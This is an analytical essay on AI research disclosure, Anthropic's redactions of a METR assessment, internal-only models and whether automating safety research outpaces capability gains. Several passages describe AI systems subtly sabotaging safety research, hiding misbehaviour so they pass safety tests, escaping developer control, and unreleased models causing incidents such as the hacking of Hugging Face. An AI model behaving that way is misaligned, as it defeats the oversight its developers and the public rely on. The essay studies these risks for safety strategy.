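Christiano wants critics to target deliberate hype rather than the safety research behind a product. As an example of good behaviour, he cites Anthropic, which he says chose to avoid publicity for its early chatbot even though it believed that demonstrations would be great for raising money. He thinks hype was likely enough that OpenAI can't have worried about it much, though he doesn't claim that OpenAI set out to create it.

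Excitement about a model can help others build similar ones, even when it conveys no technical information. One commenter on Soares's argument suspected that the excitement over GPT-3 made it much easier for researchers at Google to get the money and support to train their own large model, PaLM. He thought hyping capability work was worse than publishing it quietly, which was worse than doing it without publishing.

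Another commenter doubted that anyone could publish good capability work quietly, because so many people watch the field. DeepMind's language model Gopher got little attention, but it introduced no major new technique. The company's later Chinchilla paper got a lot of attention, and it showed that developers were training their models on too little data for their size. If this is typical, quiet publication works worst for the most important findings. And the few laboratories explicitly trying to build AGI will read an important paper even if newspapers don't cover it.

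Christiano's view also leaves open how far researchers should anticipate what their employers will do. Suppose a project does 1 unit of harm by itself and 20 more if the company builds a heavily promoted product on it. A researcher who thinks this is 70% likely should expect the project to cause 15 units of harm, unless the company would have released a similar product anyway. The estimate is the same even if the company is to blame for the hype, though someone with influence over the release may do more good by opposing the publicity than by refusing to do the research.

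### Research that stays in a drawer

Avoiding capability research altogether can make someone a worse safety researcher. A third commenter described constantly trying out ideas for improving neural networks and finding that they didn't work or that somebody had already published them. Someone who avoided every such idea would learn less about AI, and would worry more about imminent AGI because they would never find out how many promising ideas fail. A student's restraint would also have almost no effect on when AGI arrives.

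The reply accepted most of this but recommended that researchers who stumble on an important capability gain keep it secret and not pursue it. Otherwise, on this view, they should do whatever teaches them most. They can also learn by reproducing published results and testing their robustness.

This seems right for someone working alone. Withholding work is harder for a doctoral student who has to publish to get a degree, and mostly impossible for a company researcher, whose employer owns the results. A method the company doesn't publish can still speed up its own progress, especially if it uses the resulting model to help build the next one.

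Secrets also get out. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States, although the American programme had been top secret. AI researchers can take a method to a rival just by changing jobs. Suppose each person who knows the method has a 3% chance per year of doing so. If 20 people know it, the chance that it gets out within a year is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. With 200 people, the chance is more than 99%.

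Leaks reduce the benefit of not publishing. In the earlier formula, time lost = g × τ, τ is how much sooner rivals get the method because of publication. Suppose rivals would discover the method themselves after two years, but a new recruit would bring it to them after one. Publishing now would then give it to them one year early instead of two. If the method makes them 5% faster, not publishing saves about 18 days, half as much as it would without the leak.

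Competitors can also learn from a product. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, the reasoning model it previewed in September 2024, but anyone could see that such a model was possible. Four months later, DeepSeek published the method for its own reasoning model, R1. It is unclear how much o1 helped DeepSeek, but knowing that something works makes it much easier to justify spending money on it.

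### Policies on disclosure

MIRI announced one of the strictest policies in November 2018. Its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. One reason was that a better understanding of minds might help people build them as well as align them. MIRI also wanted its researchers to follow ideas without first worrying whether they were safe to share.

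The policy made it hard for outsiders to criticise the work. When MIRI later concluded that the research had largely failed, other researchers had seen too little of it to catch mistakes early, and they couldn't easily learn which approaches to avoid.

A policy of withholding everything causes duplicated work in both capabilities and safety research, but the duplication is harmful only in safety research. If five companies each waste three months on the same bad training method, capabilities advance more slowly, which is the purpose of the secrecy. Nobody benefits when five safety groups each waste that long on the same faulty test for deception.

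Anthropic's policy in 2023 was to publish safety research but generally not capability research. It said it also aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing anything. The distinction between safety and capability research is easy to apply to a new chip design or a test for deception, but not to research like RLHF, which is both.

Delaying publication is a compromise between publishing immediately and keeping work secret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, apparently for competitive reasons. If most methods leak within a year or so, a six-month delay achieves much of what permanent secrecy would, and still lets outsiders check the work eventually.

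By 2026 Anthropic was also withholding some information about safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives outside evaluators deep access to its information and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. A team from METR now has access similar to an employee's.

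### What Anthropic redacted

The most important example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic gave METR data on pre-training, reinforcement learning, compute and the benchmark scores of internal models, and let it interview staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

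METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. It also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a greater problem, because outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted the evidence as METR did.

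Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A list of what is slowing Anthropic down, or an account of how it got round an obstacle, could well help a competitor. This information is also what the public would most need to judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

Anthropic gives the same reason for its redactions that a safety researcher following the minimal-externalities rule would give for not publishing a capability finding. A company that cared only about its lead would redact the same passages, so nobody can tell from the redactions which motive mattered more. One test is whether the company will show the evidence to people who don't build AI.

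Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding the report makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

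Byrne has the better argument. A confidential copy would speed up competitors only if somebody leaked it. Each extra reader adds some risk, but a few committee members add much less than publication would. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to see the full report too, and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report.

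Companies can also withhold information that would be of little use to a rival. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR drew on the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

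Knowing how unsure Anthropic was would matter a great deal to a legislator deciding how urgently to act, and it wouldn't help anyone train a model. Using evaluators partly worked in this case, because METR had seen the private version and could publish its disagreement.

Evaluators can't entirely replace public evidence, however. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies when there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established standards. An AI evaluator has to rely largely on judgement, and Cotra thinks the field can't develop standards if that judgement is opaque. (Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.)

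Secrecy also weakens part of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei argues that sharing detailed analyses of risks with the public improves society's oversight of AI. The company could reduce the conflict by withholding methods but publishing measurements, such as how much its research has sped up and how confident it is in that estimate. This wouldn't work for every measurement, since rivals could infer what to try from a sudden jump after a change in training.

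### Keeping the strongest models internal

OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating whether to release their best models. Mills reports that some people inside and outside the companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others question whether the companies should train new ones. Supporters of internal use suggest that outsiders could still benefit from the models through specific products, for example in business, science and mathematics.

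If a company keeps a model internal, its customers can't misuse it and rivals can't train on its outputs. But publicizing results obtained with the model can still draw attention to its capabilities. For example, if an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the announcement would show everyone how capable the company's internal models had become.

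Internal models can also do damage outside the company. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models.

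The case for internal-only use is therefore fairly strong if the main worry is that criminals will misuse a model or that its release will provoke competitors. It is weak if the main worry is that a model will escape its developer's control or help the developer build more capable models too quickly. In those cases the policy may make things worse, because fewer outsiders can test the model and the public may not realise how far ahead the company is. A company that stops selling its best models also loses revenue, which would slow it down, but it might use the spare chips for research.

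Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports a newer measure that applies before release, under which Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. If a new model arrived every three months and all work on its successor stopped during the wait, each cycle would take about 15% longer. The actual slowdown is probably much smaller, since researchers can keep working with the previous model. But unlike withholding a new model from the public, the wait gives them two weeks to look for problems before the model starts to influence its successors.

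## The principle when AI systems do the research

Anthropic's 14-day wait makes sense only if its models help build their successors. When Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their advice in 2022, people did nearly all AI research, and a safety researcher could mostly avoid advancing capabilities by choosing the right topic and method. A model that can do research isn't limited to safety work. It can test another model for hidden goals and can also make that model's training cheaper.

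General capability is therefore now an input to safety research. A model that is better at writing code and planning experiments is also more useful to a safety team, so a capability gain that the minimal-externalities rule counts against a project also has a benefit. The most important choice becomes how a developer divides its AI labour, rather than which paper to write. Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies of its best model as researchers and assigns 95,000 to capabilities and 5,000 to safety. Moving another 5,000 copies to safety would probably matter far more than any one person's choice of topic.

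### Carlsmith's toy model

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), uses a simple model to explain what this labour should achieve. He puts AI capability on a single scale, on which each developer has two positions. Its capability frontier, F, is the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range, R, is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as F ≤ R, and three abilities help to keep it there:

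- *Safety progress* raises R.
- *Risk evaluation* estimates where F and R are and where they are heading.
- *Capability restraint* holds F back when it would otherwise pass R.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that F is 50 and rises by two points a month, while R is 60 and rises by one. F catches up with R after ten months, when both are at 70. After that, the developer can stay safe only by slowing F's rise to one point a month. If the developer has overestimated R by five points, F catches up after five months, when the developer still thinks it has five months left.

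In Carlsmith's model, a developer that starts with some safety margin can let capabilities rise faster than control for a while, but only if it can measure that margin and is willing to stop.

AI labour can raise both F and R. More capable AI helps to raise F, and the resulting AI helps to raise it further. Carlsmith calls this the AI capabilities feedback loop. In the AI safety feedback loop, a developer uses AI that is already safe to raise R, evaluate risks and make restraint easier, for example by helping to design agreements that rivals can verify. This makes the next level of AI safe to use as well. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it.

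Carlsmith places this in the same tradition as Bostrom's principle, linking the two through "d/acc", a version of differential technological development that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed. If AI speeds up most of the economy and safety researchers refuse to use it, they slow safety down relative to everything else, which Carlsmith calls a kind of "reverse d/acc".

A commenter on the essay objected that every developer has its own F and R, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. The commenter also doubted that F and R are separate enough to be worth distinguishing, since most actions affect both. Carlsmith replied that he knew about these complications and had left them out to keep the model simple. The second objection is another form of the problem of capability externalities. For example, a training method that raises R by three points and F by five advances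 safety but leaves the developer with less slack.

### Half as long at every level

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the model to argue that racing harms safety research even when AI systems do the research. Suppose racing makes AI development twice as fast. Each generation of AI is then the best available for only half as long, so it does half as much safety research. They conclude that less safety progress will have accumulated by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

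For example, suppose each generation does twice as much safety research per month as the one before:

| Generation | Safety research per month | Total if each generation lasts 12 months | Total if each lasts 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 96 | 48 |
| All four | | 180 | 90 |

If making the fifth generation safe takes 150 units of research, the slower developer does 30 more than it needs and the faster one falls 60 short. The AI researchers' improvement doesn't help the faster developer catch up, because the slower one gets the same researchers and uses each generation for longer.

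The faster developer could still make up the shortfall by staying at generation 4 for another seven and a half months. Getting the same 60 units from generation 1 would have taken five years. This is the best reply to the objection that slowing AI down achieves little because safety research needs capable models. The objection is right about early delays, but a delay can be very productive once the models are good at safety research.

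Carlsmith calls the best time for such a delay the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can only slow down for a limited time in total, he thinks there is a case, though not a decisive one, for doing it then. Early attempts at restraint might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice at coordinating. He also thinks people are right to distrust a developer that races ahead until the danger is close and promises to slow down at the last moment. And there may be no sweet spot, if the first AI that can help enough with safety can also take over, or it may be so narrow that developers pass through it before they can use it.

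The halving argument compares a fast developer with a slow one that has the same AI. It gives a different answer if AI research assistants are the reason for the speed and they help safety teams too. Let g be the factor by which AI speeds up capability progress, and h the factor by which it makes safety research more productive. Each level of capability then lasts 1/g as long, and the amount of safety research done at that level is

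h/g

times what people would have done alone. If AI doubles both, the amount stays the same. If it doubles capability progress but raises the productivity of safety research by only half, the amount falls to 75%.

Even if h equals g, anything AI can't speed up gets less time. Soares worried about this for serial research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also mention legislation, public deliberation and the adjustment of institutions. They expect competition to draw human and AI labour away from safety as well. If the pace of AI progress doubles and the share of labour working on safety falls from 10% to 5%, only a quarter as much safety research gets done at each level of AI capability.

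### Why safety may be harder to speed up

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect h to be lower than g, because safety is harder to measure. An AI system looking for a better training method can try 1,000 variations and keep whichever scores highest on a set of difficult problems. Searching for a safer method this way requires a score that improves only when the model becomes safer, but a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour also gets a good score.

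Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed safety methods work, and all 10 pass a test, along with 5% of the others. About 60 methods pass, but only one in six of them works. In capability research, failures soon become obvious because the next model performs worse than expected, but a failed safety method may go unnoticed until the model can do serious damage. Using more AI labour to propose methods adds more false successes that people have to find.

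The current research abilities of AI systems also suggest that they will speed up capability research more than alignment research. Anthropic finds that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and much of alignment research consists of working out what to test.

Deliberate sabotage would make the difference larger. Carlsmith worries that a power-seeking AI system could do good work on capabilities and subtly bad work on safety, because it wouldn't want the safety research to succeed. People who can't evaluate the work reliably would have trouble telling sabotage from an honest mistake.

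However, AI systems that do research are in some ways easier to supervise than people. Chan and colleagues point out that these systems leave extensive records of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. Automating routine tasks could also give people more time for oversight, although companies might use that time to advance capabilities instead. Some safety work, such as finding inputs that get past a model's refusals, is easy to score, so AI may speed it up as much as it speeds up capability research. But research on whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals may fall behind.

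### How much faster progress has become

The best public estimate of the capability speedup comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

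The figure is only 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference affects how much time is available at each level of capability. A step that used to take a year takes six months if progress is twice as fast, and nearly nine if it is 1.4 times as fast.

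Excluding unreleased models makes the acceleration harder to see. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. He thinks adding internal models made that explanation untenable, and doing so raised an earlier estimate from 1.7 to about 1.9. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a similar acceleration, 1.97, using another indicator from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

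Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That acceleration was about as large as the one at Anthropic, and it happened when AI could do much less research.

METR tried to separate the causes of the recent acceleration. Lorica writes that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI assistance. They think other factors mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If returns diminish as steeply as Christiano's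 earlier guess implied, Anthropic would have needed about five times as many human researchers to get the same speedup.

A large increase in research labour is plausible. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output has more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. As a rough illustration, if output is proportional to √(code × other work), eight times the code with the same other work gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

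Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

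Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup in its own research, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

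Both accounts may be right. The interview came more than a month after the report, and AI could also have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, perhaps because the easiest improvements were running out. But an executive promoting new models has a reason to make the process sound impressive, so the October measurements deserve more weight than the remark. They also make it risky to assume that METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to the whole field.

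All these figures concern g. Without a figure for h, the effect on safety research, nobody can tell whether automating research is making the situation safer or more dangerous.

### Best investment or largest externality

Some people, including Carlsmith, conclude that tools for automating safety research are now the best differential investment. He considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI labour for safety. Companies will automate capability research whatever safety researchers do, because they expect to profit from it. If alignment research still depends on human labour by then, that labour will limit how fast R rises while automation speeds up F. Carlsmith thinks developers would then probably lose control of their AI unless they held back capabilities for a long time, which he expects to be difficult. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*,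 he discloses that he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself.

Others conclude that the same tools are the largest capability externality yet. A system that can propose, run and interpret alignment experiments can do the same for most machine learning experiments. Doing research is a general capability, so training an AI to do better safety research directly produces the capability gains that the minimal-externalities rule is meant to avoid. There is also no natural stopping point. If the current model makes safety research twice as productive, a more capable one might make it four times as productive, and a developer can use this reasoning to justify every new model.

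Carlsmith acknowledges that this work could accelerate capabilities, and that the idea could provide cover for dangerous development or distract people from restraint. He also worries that companies won't invest enough in the work. The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team supports that worry. The team was supposed to build an automated alignment researcher, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and reportedly never kept the promise.

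By the h/g formula, a tool helps only if it speeds up safety research by a larger factor than it speeds up capabilities. If a tool makes safety research 50% more productive and speeds up capability progress by 10%, the amount of safety research at each capability level rises by 36% (1.5/1.1). A general research assistant that speeds up both by 50% leaves that amount unchanged and gives legislators a third less time.

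The tools most likely to satisfy the principle are those that get more safety work out of existing models, such as a system for catching sabotaged safety experiments or a set of practice tasks in interpretability. Training a model to be a better researcher in general is much more likely to violate it. Hendrycks gave similar advice about moral philosophy, which was to start from existing capabilities and keep the work narrow. Even narrow tools can have side effects, since a reliable way to check AI-written experiments would also remove an obstacle to automating capability research.

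### What would settle it

The two conclusions make different predictions about how companies will use their AI labour. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, several of which could help to test these predictions:

| What to measure | Result that favours investing in safety automation | Result that favours treating it as an externality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research compute that goes to safety | It rises at least as fast as progress speeds up | It stays flat or falls |
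| Productivity gains that staff report | Safety teams gain at least as much as pre-training teams | Pre-training teams gain more |
| AI performance on research tasks | Safety tasks improve as early as capability tasks | Capability tasks improve first |

The share of AI labour that goes to safety is the most informative of these because it shows what companies do with an ability they already have. Companies can also change it quickly, and few other tools could achieve as much. If speed rises with the square root of research labour, as in Gan's race model, a company that moves from 10% safety and 90% capabilities to 20% and 80% slows its capability progress by only about 6%. Safety research at each capability level roughly doubles if it is proportional to labour, and rises by 50% if it has the same diminishing returns as capability research.

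Productivity is harder to measure. Staff surveys are cheap, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues also suggest randomised experiments that compare people working with AI, people working alone and AI working alone. These would be more objective but much more expensive. Existing tests of AI systems as researchers mostly cover software engineering, so a meaningful comparison between safety and capabilities research would require more tests for safety research.

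Companies already hold much of the information on how they use compute, but they would have to sort it by purpose and may not want rivals to see it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for reporting it confidentially, possibly with only industry-wide totals. Someone independent would still have to check how companies categorize their compute. Counts of OpenAI's safety staff already differ widely depending on who is included, and a company could likewise classify compute spent making a product more reliable as safety research.
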